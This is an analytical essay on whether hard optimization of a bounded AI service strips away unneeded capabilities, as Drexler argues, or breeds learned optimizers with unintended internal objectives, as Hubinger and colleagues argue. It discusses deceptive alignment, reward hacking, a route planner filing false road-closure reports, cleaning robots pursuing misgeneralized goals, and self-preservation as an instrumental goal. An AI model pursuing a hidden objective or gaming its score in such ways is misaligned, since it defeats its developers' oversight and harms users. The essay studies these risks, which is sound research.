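# Whether strong optimization on a bounded task constrains or empowers a learned AI service

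## Services, training and the two places where optimization happens

Comprehensive AI Services is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence may develop, set out in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler describes a growing stock of separate systems, each doing a job that somebody wants done, including building further systems, rather than one machine with a mind's range of abilities and purposes of its own. The report claims that the harder developers optimize such a system for a limited task, the less it will be able to do anything else, because abilities that the task does not use take up resources and efficient design drops them.

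*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in June 2019 by Hubinger, van Merwijk and three colleagues, raises a different worry. It argues that training can produce a system that runs its own search toward an objective nobody wrote down, because a general problem-solver sometimes scores best. The paper cites Drexler's report and thanks him for comments. The disagreement that grew out of the two texts is about what happens when developers push an AI system very hard to do well at one limited task. The pressure may remove whatever the task does not need, or it may build general problem-solving machinery inside the system, aimed at something other than the task.

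### How training produces a fixed system

A neural network is a very large formula. A translation network takes a sentence as a list of numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each word that might come next in the translation. What the formula computes depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, mostly random before training.

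A search procedure, rather than a person, sets the network's parameters. Developers first choose a training objective, the score by which training selects a system. For translation, this is typically the probability that the network gives to a human translator's version of the same sentence. The standard search procedure, gradient descent, takes a batch of sentence pairs, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the score, shifts each parameter slightly in the better direction, and moves on to the next batch. After many such steps, the developers stop training, freeze the parameters and put the system into use.

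Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, the system's output "no longer depends on the base objective", their term for the training objective. A user who pastes in an email in Portuguese supplies no reference translation, and the answer doesn't need to be scored. The network's parameters determine how it translates the email. Scoring during training shaped those parameters but plays no further role.

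Drexler relies on the same separation. Developers typically use learning algorithms to make products that do not contain those algorithms, and he sees little reason for an online translator to include an AI developer's apparatus. The heavy use of data and computation happens during development, which also produces upgrades by drawing on pooled experience from many copies in use. He grants that one system can both learn and act, but argues that it need not.

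### Services and bounded tasks

Here, an AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In an earlier talk with the same title as the report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler described these systems more casually as doing something that someone supposedly wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources.

A bounded task has an objective limited in space, time and scope, so remote or later effects add no value. Drexler's example is machine translation, which maps an input text to an output text and is then finished. If a company has a contract translated from German, the service's score depends on the quality of the English text. Whether the deal closes next month and what the company thinks of German suppliers don't affect the score. An objective such as "keep this client happy for the next ten years" would not be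 bounded in this way, because almost anything the system could influence might count.

A service with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler expects that deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would improve translation, and he is happy for a service to have it at a superhuman level. He thinks effective optimization would keep all of the service's computation devoted to translating, if the objective weighs efficiency as well as quality.

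The definition of a service specifies what a system delivers but not how it became able to deliver it. This matters more now than in 2019, when a translation system was usually a network trained to translate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the field's yearly competition, places language models that received only a written instruction to translate alongside participants' systems. Such a general model provides a translation service while it translates, but its makers did not optimize it for translation alone, so it is poor evidence about what optimizing for one bounded task does to a system.

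### Optimized for something, or optimizing for something

Gradient descent searches over parameters, but the system it produces may or may not do any searching itself. Hubinger and colleagues base their paper on this distinction. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. A human designer searched through possible caps for one that would hold water.

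The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against the idea that we can recognize optimizers by their effects, where a thing optimizes some quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would have been without the thing. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes for his bank balance, since he would not be earning without a liver. He concluded that the definition has to refer to how a system works inside. He later reported that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a definition, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise one exists. This is a handicap for everything that follows, because two careful people can examine the same network and disagree about whether it searches.

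Run-time search is optimization that a finished system does while it works on a case, as opposed to optimization done beforehand in training. Clear examples exist, mostly because people built them. As Yudkowsky remarked in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue had to build it only once, while the machine had to optimize each game individually.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry covering all 23 translation directions of this year's competition. For each stretch of source text, a language model writes a series of candidate translations, one after another, with a prompt that asks for refinement. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and a round-robin vote decides which one the system submits. On the previous year's benchmark, this method clearly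 beat scoring each candidate separately and keeping the top one. The system therefore selects from a set of options by a criterion after training, and the whole process is visible because the team designed it.

A learned optimizer is a network that performs a search nobody designed. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score, and the resulting computation amounts to generating options and picking the ones that do well by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they give as "below", the counterpart of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. This report uses the plainer terms "learned optimizer" and "internal objective". The claim is only that the network as a whole runs this kind of algorithm, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining a little agent inside it. In 2019 they had no dangerous example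 and argued from theory, expecting learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

Programmers write the training objective but not the internal one, which is whatever criterion gave good scores in training, and more than one criterion may fit. In the paper's example, an agent learns to get through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two criteria lead it to different places, and nobody can tell from its training scores which way it will go.

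Such ties are settled by inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that score equally well. Developers add some of this bias on purpose, for example by penalizing large parameters. Some comes from the design of the network. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend toward simple functions even without such a penalty. A method can also favor solutions that take little time to compute. Both sides of the dispute depend heavily on inductive bias, because both predict which of many equally good systems training will produce.

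Hubinger and colleagues addressed Drexler's model and thought that dividing AI into services would not, by itself, keep learned optimizers out. In that model, services build other services, in a chain that ends with the one a customer uses. The last service could turn out to be a learned optimizer. So could one of the builders in the middle, and then a system with its own internal objective would be designing the next service.

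### Counting optimization in bits

Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favors systems that score better on an objective. We can measure it in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates, so "harder" optimization means more bits.

Take a developer with 1,024 candidate translation systems and a test that ranks them without ties. Discarding the worse half leaves 512. Doing it again leaves 256, and after ten rounds there is one system left. Since 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024, picking out the best system takes 10 bits. A less demanding developer who would accept any of the best 32 needs only 5. Yudkowsky's general recipe is to take the share of all possibilities that are at least as good as the one achieved, and count how many halvings it takes to get down to that share:

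bits = log₂ (all possibilities ÷ possibilities at least as good as the result)

The scale is logarithmic, so 20 bits means picking the best of about a million options. Training a real network selects from a much larger space of parameter settings, and nobody can calculate how many bits that amounts to. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the same is true of the great majority of real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to reason with.

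Bits don't measure the effort a search takes. A developer who tests all 1,024 systems and one who finds the winner by a clever shortcut have both achieved 10 bits, with very different amounts of effort. Several readers raised this complaint under Yudkowsky's post, and one proposed using "power" for what shows in the result and "effort" or "pressure" for what the search puts in. This report uses the terms more loosely and gives the effort separately where it matters. Bits are also relative to a particular score. Ten bits of selection on a translation test mean that the winner is the best of 1,024 systems at that test, which did not select for its other abilities.

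Bits can measure optimization both in training and in the running service. If a service drafts eight translations of a paragraph and reliably keeps the best, it has added about 3 bits for that paragraph, and it must repeat the selection for the next one. Training is done once and benefits every later text. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training, the running system, or both. Their case for learned optimizers starts from the question of where those bits are easier to get.

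### Three meanings of "narrow"

Both camps talk about narrow tasks, but they do not always mean the same thing. A task can have a narrow objective, where the score depends on very little, such as the quality of one output text. It can involve only a few kinds of input. Or it can have a narrow range of effects, where the system's outputs can change little in the world.

A program that plays tic-tac-toe has a narrow objective, a narrow range of cases and narrow direct effects. A controller for the floodgates of a single dam has the modest objective of keeping the water level steady and sees much the same situations every year, but it can flood a valley. General-purpose translation has a narrow objective and, as long as it only returns text to whoever asked, fairly narrow direct effects. But its range of cases is enormous, including contracts, jokes, love letters and chemistry papers.

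Drexler's conditions for safe optimization are that the objective be bounded and that it penalize effects outside the task. Hubinger and colleagues care most about the range of cases. They expect learned optimizers where situations vary too much for responses prepared in training to cover them. When they recommend restricting tasks, they want to reduce this variety, and they suggest separate AI services as a way to do so. Yet translation, Drexler's example of a safe service, is narrow by his standard but looks very broad by theirs.

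## Drexler's case that strong optimization constrains a service

Drexler bases his argument on the narrowness of the objective, not on the range of cases. He disputes an assumption he found common in discussions of AI risk, that more "optimization power" gives a system a wider range of abilities and so makes it more dangerous. He notes that people who say this usually have in mind open-ended goals and weak limits on resources. When the task is bounded and resource use is penalized, he thinks more optimization can instead narrow a system's abilities and make it less dangerous.

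### The race car and the bus

Drexler expects software strongly optimized for one task to lack abilities the task doesn't need, as vehicles do. A competitive race car can't carry a load of passengers because its designers left out the seats and headroom, which would add weight and drag. A bus, likewise, will never set a land speed record. If a translation system and a vehicle path planner are both efficient, he expects that neither will ever be able to do the other's task, because the unused ability would make it less efficient.

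Drexler also argues more generally that a great many designs would do a job passably, far fewer would do it well, and typically only one would do it as well as possible. A developer who insists on the best design therefore has very little freedom in choosing the system's structure and behavior. Selecting the best design also eliminates whatever odd abilities the rejected designs had.

This is right, but it only shows that few designs survive, and those designs may still include abilities the task doesn't need. If every top-scoring translator happened to contain a general problem-solver, strong optimization would constrain the system to contain one. Optimization strips a race car of unneeded parts because each extra kilogram slows it on every lap, which is an unusually strict penalty. An unused ability in a neural network might occupy parameters that would otherwise be idle, without slowing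 the network down.

Drexler answers that developers can set the penalty for computation themselves. Its weight need not match the price of computing, and can instead be "chosen to shape the system under development". A company with more processors than it can use could still train its translator as if processors were scarce.

The penalty on resource use also applies to planning. A classic worry about powerful AI is that a badly specified goal will lead to a perverse plan, one that scores well in a way the developers never imagined and has nasty side effects. Drexler points out that working out such a plan takes information, a model of the relevant part of the world, and computing time.

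Suppose a bakery uses a service to plan its delivery routes and scores it on minutes of driving. The service could save time by sending a navigation app false reports of a road closure, so that other drivers stay away. To come up with this, it would need a model of how the app handles reports and how drivers react, which ordinary route planning doesn't require. If training penalizes the extra modeling enough, the service never learns it, and this prevents the trick even if nobody at the bakery has thought of it. Drexler sees this as a way to avoid risks that nobody has considered.

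A penalty on computation deters a trick only if it exceeds what the trick gains. If false reports would save an hour a day and the extra modeling needs little computation, optimization that penalizes computation still favors the false reports. The penalty applies equally to honest and dishonest ways of saving time, so the argument needs more than the penalty.

### The conditions of the claim

Drexler expects optimization to constrain capabilities and reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and when it penalizes both resource use and off-task effects. He calls these natural conditions for AI services.

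A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in conversation around 1990 that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. That goal is only about chess, but it sets no limit on time or material. If the objective instead covers one game, played within an hour, with a penalty for every resource the system uses, acquiring more hardware mostly lowers the system's score.

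When the objective is bounded, remote and long-term effects add no value, so the optimization neither aims at them nor avoids them. For example, if the bakery scores a delivery service only on driving minutes, the service's score doesn't drop when its vans block an ambulance bay. Drexler argues that once the objective also penalizes such effects, stronger optimization will tend to actively reduce them.

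Penalizing unwanted effects is much harder than penalizing resource use. Developers can count parameters and processor time exactly, but for effects they need some measure of what people would mind. Drexler proposes using another AI system that learns from large bodies of human opinion to predict approval and disapproval. He regards building this predictor as another bounded task. Even so, the safety of the original service depends on the predictor's quality. That dependence matters little for a translator that returns a text and stops, but it matters a good deal for the bakery's vans.

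Drexler extends the argument to the systems that build services, where Hubinger and colleagues thought learned optimizers could arise. He argues that designing a system for a given task, with given machines and in an acceptably short time, involves no open-ended activity in the world, and that the same holds for designing the systems that do the designing. Optimized components of a development system, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This applies only to off-task thinking, since a component that designs other systems may well have to search and plan to do its job, and optimization will preserve as much searching and planning as the job rewards.

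### Putting a price on capabilities

Drexler writes of objectives that weigh quality against efficiency, but he gives no formula for what such an objective removes. The formula and numbers below are a reconstruction of his argument and do not come from him. Suppose that training selects the set of capabilities with the highest net score:

net score = task value − price × resource cost

Suppose a developer is training a translation service that could contain any combination of three capabilities. Grammar adds 10 to the value of the translations and uses 2 units of resources. Causal reasoning adds 3 and uses 4. It helps with sentences like "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", where choosing between "il" and "elle" in French requires knowing which object was too big. Route planning adds 0 and uses 1.

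| Capabilities in the service | Net score at price 1 | At price 0.5 | At price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Grammar and causal reasoning | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Grammar and route planning | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| All three | 6 | 9.5 | 13 |

The four combinations without grammar score lower at each of these resource penalties. At a penalty of 1, grammar alone scores highest. At 0.5, grammar and causal reasoning together score highest. At 0, the service scores 13 with or without route planning, so nothing in the objective removes it. In general, a capability stays if its value per unit of resources is greater than the penalty. That ratio is 5 for grammar, 0.75 for causal reasoning and 0 for route planning.

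Picking the best of the eight combinations takes 3 bits of optimization. At price 0.5, a developer who applies only 2 bits ends up with one of the top two, one of which includes route planning. The third bit eliminates that one. At price 0, 2 bits lead to the same pair, but the two tie, so further optimization on this objective can't separate them and the training method's inductive bias decides. Stronger optimization selects more exactly whichever combination the price makes best.

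When the price of computing rises from 0.5 to 1, the service loses its causal reasoning, and the value of its translations drops from 13 to 10. A developer who charges more for computing than it costs gets a leaner system but a worse translator, and a competitor who doesn't do this will have the better product. Drexler is right that developers can shape a system by choosing the weights, but they may have to give up some quality to do it.

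A price is also different from a limit, and the definition of a service guarantees only limits. Suppose the developer sets no price but caps resources at 7 units. All three capabilities fit, so route planning may stay. With a cap of 6, grammar and causal reasoning use every unit, so route planning must be dropped. With a cap of 5, causal reasoning no longer fits beside grammar, which leaves 3 units free, and route planning can return. Tightening the cap from 6 to 5 thus lets a useless capability replace a useful one. A cap reliably removes surplus only if better capabilities would use every unit, which is a good reason to ask for costs as well as bounds, as Drexler does.

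The example treats capabilities like seats in a car, as separate parts that each need their own resources. This is its least realistic feature, because capabilities in a trained network can share most of their internal mechanisms.

### Missing information and outside tools

Some constraints hold regardless of a system's resources. Drexler argues that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs. Inference can extend the information a system has, but only within limits. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The same limit applies to groups of systems, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however cryptic its messages are. Developers also control what a system remembers. A translation system that starts every job from the same frozen state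 can't accumulate information about its customers over the years.

Drexler concedes that the edges of a system's abilities are fuzzy, but he expects abilities far from its task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent". This is plausible for a system trained from scratch on images, because its training data contains no proofs. It is less plausible for a general language model instructed to translate.

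Outside tools offer another kind of control. If a system can use an efficient external resource during training, Drexler expects that, under appropriate optimization pressure, it won't develop the same capability internally. Suppose the translator can call a separate reasoning service that supplies the same 3 points of value using 1 unit instead of 4. With a penalty of 1 point per unit, the call raises the net score from 8 to 10. A private copy would add no value and lower the score by 4, so optimization would leave it out. The service as a whole now reasons about causes, but developers can see where it does so, because each use involves an identifiable component that they can test separately.

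This too depends on resources having a positive price. If they are free, the objective gives the translator no reason to avoid duplicating the tool. Drexler's collection of measures comes partly from a report he wrote in 2015. He writes that by listing them he is not asserting that any particular one will be necessary or sufficient.

### Broad knowledge behind one task

Withholding information does little to constrain a general-purpose translation system, which may need to know about nearly anything. Drexler therefore separates limits on what a system knows from limits on what training makes it do.

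Drexler's evidence is Google's translation research of 2016 and 2017. Google trained a single network to handle 12 language pairs, using 278 million parameters, no more than the network for a single pair. It came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair systems. The researchers then looked at the numbers the network computed between receiving a sentence and producing its translation. These were similar for sentences with the same meaning, even in different languages, and clearly different for sentences with different meanings. Drexler infers that the network represented meaning in a form largely independent of language.

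So training on a bounded task had produced something quite general, and the network was still only a translator. This supports Drexler's claim that knowledge and task focus are compatible, but it is harder to reconcile with his argument from resource use. To a customer who needs only one of the 12 pairs, the other 11 are off-task, yet they required no extra parameters and reduced quality only modestly. When capabilities share machinery, adding one more can take far fewer resources than building it alone. If route planning used 0.01 units of resources instead of 1, optimization would still penalize it, but so slightly that only very exact optimization would remove the capability.

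The effect of optimization also depends on which resource developers penalize. Drexler describes a later Google network with 137 billion parameters, divided into specialized "experts", of which only a few work on any given input. This design increased the network's capacity more than a thousandfold with only minor losses in computational efficiency. A penalty on computing time would barely affect the knowledge stored in unused experts, but a penalty on size would affect it. Drexler expects the divisions between experts to be soft, since a module for the history of chemistry would benefit from the chemistry knowledge in other modules. Developers would divide the network for efficiency and not to restrict what any part can do.

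He adds that nobody needed a formal definition of translation to build any of this. The training data, the scoring and the resource limits define the task implicitly. This is convenient, but the task's boundary then lies wherever those choices put it, which may not be where the developers think it is.

Drexler calls the range of tasks that resemble translation "an open question". He warns that similar understanding, used for unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations, could create enormous risks.

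### What "both costly and irrelevant" leaves in

Drexler states his claim with varying strength. In one place he says that, for any bounded task, the idea that optimizing performance means relaxing constraints on behavior is "exactly wrong". Elsewhere he writes that optimization pressures "will tend to exclude" off-task investments. His most careful statement is that a system that provides services to other systems might perform unknown tasks, but that those tasks will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives".

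Drexler's argument supports the claim that strong optimization removes capabilities that are both irrelevant to the task and resource-intensive. An irrelevant capability can survive if it takes few extra resources, for example as a by-product of machinery the task needs. Causal reasoning takes substantial resources but survives at a price of 0.5 because it is relevant. A capability is relevant here if it raises the score, whether or not the developers had it in mind. The false road closures would therefore be relevant to the bakery's objective, unless the objective penalized them.

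The sentence therefore allows a general search procedure if the procedure improves performance enough to justify the computing resources it uses. Suppose a planner improves the translation of difficult legal texts and would work equally well on military logistics. Optimization that accounts for computing resources penalizes the planner's size and running time, but adds no penalty for the other things it could do. Such optimization works against machinery that adds nothing to performance on the task. It has no direct effect on general machinery that happens to do the job with the fewest resources.

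One of Drexler's proposals shows how general the result can be. He imagines developers on the verge of building opaque, self-improving systems that they have good reason not to trust. They return to an earlier, safer version and repeat the development, this time aiming for a compact "learning kernel" from which they can grow specialized systems. Systems compete to minimize a weighted sum of the kernel's length in bits and the resources it uses when it grows, with most of the weight on length. The kernel must still be able to produce systems for a broad range of demonstration tasks, which might include translation, robot control, spacecraft design and theorem proving.

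Drexler expects this competition to strip out virtually all knowledge of the world, including geography, history and chemistry, and with it any plausible basis for dangerous plans. Training data can later supply whatever each specialized system needs. A general ability to learn remains, because enough different tasks depend on it to justify the length it adds. Drexler wants this outcome, and thinks the kernel is safe because it knows so little. But this is his most explicit example of an objective with a penalty for complexity, and the penalty removes knowledge and keeps generality, almost inevitably given such a broad set of tasks.

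Drexler also acknowledges limits to his argument. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that individually harmless services could show risky, agent-like behavior when developers connect them. He asks for further study of when this would happen.

### Drexler's later restatement

Drexler returns to the argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that draws together two years of articles from his online newsletter. He argues that bounded tasks do not give rise to convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that would help with almost any long-term aim. In his view, completing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, and optimizing it means using fewer resources. That last step again requires an objective that penalizes resource use, because a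 service with only a budget can use all of it without lowering its score.

The essay relies less than Drexler did in 2019 on what optimization does inside a single network, and more on how people organize many systems. AI systems propose competing plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialized systems carry out bounded pieces of the work, and others monitor the results. Drexler wants this structure to make the results trustworthy without anyone having to guarantee that every component is reliable. In a note, he lists reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended job) and deceptive alignment among the real risks that remain. Deceptive alignment is Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimizer that acts as its developers want during training because this serves a different objective of its own. Drexler considers these risks engineering and governance problems,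 and denies that they follow inevitably from capability.

In *The Resource Frame*, which he substantially revised in January 2026, Drexler argues that training rewards performance on tasks. The system's own survival isn't part of the objective, so he sees no reason to expect a basic drive to survive. He accepts, however, that language models learn from the writing of people who value their existence and pursue power, and that a model can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. Cost-sensitive optimization wouldn't reliably remove the patterns, because they help predict what people write. Drexler is still optimistic because he thinks learned patterns depend on context and are easier to modify than a drive that organizes the whole system.

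Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is on his opponents, because they need a claim about all sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that some designs and ways of developing them keep capable systems bounded and steerable. This claim is much easier to defend than his 2019 statement about any bounded task. But a critic can grant that such designs exist and still ask what developers will get if they optimize hard for performance without taking special care to choose one.

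## The case that optimization selects for general problem-solvers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can favor a learned optimizer, because on some tasks running a search is the easiest way to score well, and that the optimizer's internal objective may then differ from the training objective. Both claims are compatible with Drexler's most careful statement, because a search that improves the score is relevant to the task.

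### Storing answers or finding them

Training can give a system responses worked out in advance, or a procedure for working out a response when a case arises. A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training doesn't need to produce a system that searches through moves. Chess has far too many positions for a few simple rules to cover. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search, which tries a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, and picks the move that leads to the best positions. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search itself.

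One advantage of search is that it only has to find a good answer for the case at hand, even if that case never came up in training, whereas a stored response has to suit every case that triggers it.

A search procedure can also be much shorter than the behavior it produces. In the paper's example, training contains a single maze, and the system must output a path through it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the path has 10,000 two-way forks. Storing every turn would take 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze it receives might take 2,000, however long the maze is. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it will select the program, and the system will be able to solve all mazes after training on one.

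This example is awkward for Drexler because the task is extremely narrow. The ability to solve other mazes is off-task, but a penalty on length favors keeping it because the specialized alternative is longer. His proposed competition for a compact "learning kernel" gives most of its weight to length, so it would also favor the more general solution.

The example needs strong pressure toward simplicity. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, objects that modern training gives a network a fixed amount of computation and doesn't optimize strongly for short descriptions. A network that searches uses computation and memory that could have gone into better stored responses. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on running time to work against learned optimizers. They also note that compression needs structure to exploit, so a network trained to classify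 random noise can only memorize.

### How much search training should buy

Hubinger and colleagues put the argument about adapting to new cases into a small mathematical model. Let P be the bits of optimization that training applies. The task has N distinct cases, each needing a completely different response. The finished system does x bits of run-time search on each case, and building a searcher that can do this takes f(x) of the training bits. The rest of the training goes into tuning stored responses, and it has to cover all N cases. The search doesn't have to be shared out, because the system runs it afresh each time. So each case receives

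bits per case = (P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible, with f(x) no greater than P.

Each extra bit of search adds one bit to the total but reduces tuning's contribution by f′(x)/N bits, where f′(x) is the number of training bits needed for that extra bit of search. More search therefore raises the total as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each further bit of search takes more training bits than the last (f is convex), the total is highest where f′(x) = N. If there are too few training bits to reach that point, all of them should go to search.

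The paper does not specify f, so this section uses f(x) = x² bits as an illustration, and the numbers that follow from it are not the paper's results. Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best amount of search is N/2, which takes N²/4 bits to build.

| Distinct cases (N) | Training bits (P) | Search per case (x) | Tuning per case | Total per case | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
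| 4 | 10,000 | 2 | 2,499 | 2,501 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |

With four cases, a hundredfold increase in training adds no search. With 100 cases, the best amount of search is 50 bits, which takes 2,500 bits of training. A developer with 100 bits of training can get just 10 bits of search. A developer with 10,000 gets the full 50 and uses the remaining training for tuning. Even with a million bits of training, search would stay at 50 bits out of a total of 10,025.

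So in this model, harder optimization builds more run-time search only until it can build the amount that N favors. The model does not consider how bounded the objective is. Translation has a bounded objective, but its N is enormous if every text counts as a distinct case.

A system may also need a lot of machinery before its search achieves anything. Hubinger and colleagues raise this because gradient descent improves a system in small steps and may never reach a design whose half-built versions score badly. Suppose any search requires 1,000 training bits on top of x². With four cases, search is then never worth building. With 100 cases, 1,000 bits of training still produce no search, since the machinery would use all of them. But 2,000 bits can produce about 32 bits of search per case, compared with 20 from tuning alone. In this example, extra pressure turns a system that doesn't search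 into one that does.

### Weak points of the model

The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions. Readers found several when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

The most important assumption is that each case needs a completely distinct response. One reader pointed out that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, did very well across tasks while predicting text the same way for all of them. When cases overlap, tuning for one also helps with the others, and training doesn't have to divide its effort among N separate cases. Translation must be partly like this, because a contract and a love letter share most of their grammar. The effective N is then much smaller than the number of possible texts, though nobody knows how much smaller. Hubinger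 and colleagues admit that N is vague, because the count depends on how finely one distinguishes cases. For example, an environment might always have the same broad features with random details, or it might contain two families of similar cases.

Another assumption is that building a searcher takes about the same effort whatever the environment, because optimization is a general algorithm. A commenter called this "blatantly false". Many problems that are hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way streets is hard in general but easy if the streets never loop back. An author replied that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, but softened the claim that the effort is "independent" of the environment to "relatively independent". The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly",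 and the exchange ended without agreement.

The commenter's point supports Drexler's position more than the exchange suggests. If a searcher that exploits its task's structure is easier to build or quicker to run than a general one, strong optimization should favor the specialized searcher. Such a system would be a learned optimizer, but it might be useless outside its task. The toy model addresses how much a system searches, and it would take a further argument, such as the one from the maze, to show that the search would work on anything else.

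The model also measures training in bits, which nobody can calculate for a real network, and it leaves out the computation the system needs to search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues say only that available computing power must limit x at some point.

### Whether stored heuristics would be enough

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good answer without any search. In the same forum thread, a commenter argued that heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks, given a large enough network and enough training. He expected this even for chess, and was sure that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, would still play very well without its tree search. One of the authors estimated that it would play at about International Master level without the search, which is very strong but not superhuman. The author also suspected that AlphaZero's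 network already did some search internally, but neither of them could check this.

The commenter added that search only works well if the system can tell which options it has, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games. Developers did not supply a perfect simulator for the video games Dota and StarCraft, and they built strong players for those games without tree search.

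Another reader answered with a game designed to defeat heuristics. The player starts with a random string of characters and adds either A or B on each turn. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 then replaces the whole string with one that looks unrelated. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit of the result is 1. No string gives a usable hint about the next move, so the player has to search through the 1,024 possible sequences of moves. The commenter accepted that some tasks are like this and limited his claim to "realistic" ones, which he said he didn't yet know how to define.

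Researchers have since found evidence of learned planning inside some game-playing networks, so training can produce it, but this doesn't show how often it does so on ordinary tasks. A parent in the thread described a child who began each new logic puzzle game with trial and error and a lot of backtracking. The child then started to recognize solutions early, sometimes at a glance, until the levels changed and the trial and error returned. If a network works in a similar way, a service whose cases stop changing may need little search after enough training, while one that keeps receiving new kinds of cases will still need it.

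Whether training produces a learned optimizer also depends on the type of network. A network that learns the right output for every input separately, like a lookup table, can never be one. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely in networks that can carry out a wide range of computations, and in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them, which gives them more time to finish a long calculation.

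Tasks that involve people may also encourage search. People plan and pursue goals, so a system that predicts them has to reason about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues think the system could probably reuse the machinery for that reasoning to do its own optimization. One reader tested this inference on other subjects and found that it fails for photosynthesis, since a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't thereby photosynthesize. The reader found it more plausible for arithmetic, though the machinery for reasoning about arithmetic may still differ from the machinery for doing a sum. Optimization is probably closer to arithmetic, since it is hard to predict what a good chess player will do without working out good moves. This matters for translation and most other language services, because people write texts for a purpose.

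### An internal objective that nobody wrote

Suppose that training does produce a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the two objectives with a pair of equations:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the behavior they produce. E means the average over cases, and "argmax" means the choice that makes the quantity largest. In the first line, training picks the parameters whose behavior scores best on the training objective, O_base. In the second, the network picks the behavior that does best on its internal objective, O_mesa. No real network is an ideal optimizer, but assuming one makes the gap between the two objectives easy to see. O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line, so training affects it only through the behavior it leads to.

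Training a thousand times longer in the maze with red doors would produce a better navigator but would not separate "reach a door" from "reach something red". The developers would have to add mazes where the two objectives require different actions. More optimization pressure can't replace this variety, just as it couldn't remove a useless capability when resources were free.

Sometimes a system ends up with the wrong objective even when the training data contains the answer. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a system that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light, so selection based only on behavior can't distinguish them.

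In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot's internal objective is to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so it cleans well. After deployment, it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Another robot's objective is for as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans because its model of the world wrongly treats the dirt it picks up as destroyed. It stops being useful when that model improves. In both cases, better capabilities make the result worse, even though cleaning a room is a modest task.

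The limits of a bounded task are part of the training objective, but the trained system may not learn them either. If every training job ends when the room is clean, an internal objective that ends there can earn the same score as one that continues afterward.

One forum commenter doubted that real systems would divide so neatly into an objective and the ability to pursue it. He thought training might produce something more like a person, with broad abilities and no single fixed goal, who may want a family one year and a life of public service the next. The equations would then be a poor description. This isn't very reassuring, though, because developers would have even less basis for predicting what a service will do in an unfamiliar situation.

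### The two places in a chain of services

A learned optimizer could arise in two places in a chain of services, and the last service is the simpler case. The service that builds it, or the whole chain above it, acts as the training process, so the last service is in the same position as the maze agent. A translator, for example, might have learned to seek something that correlated with good translations in training.

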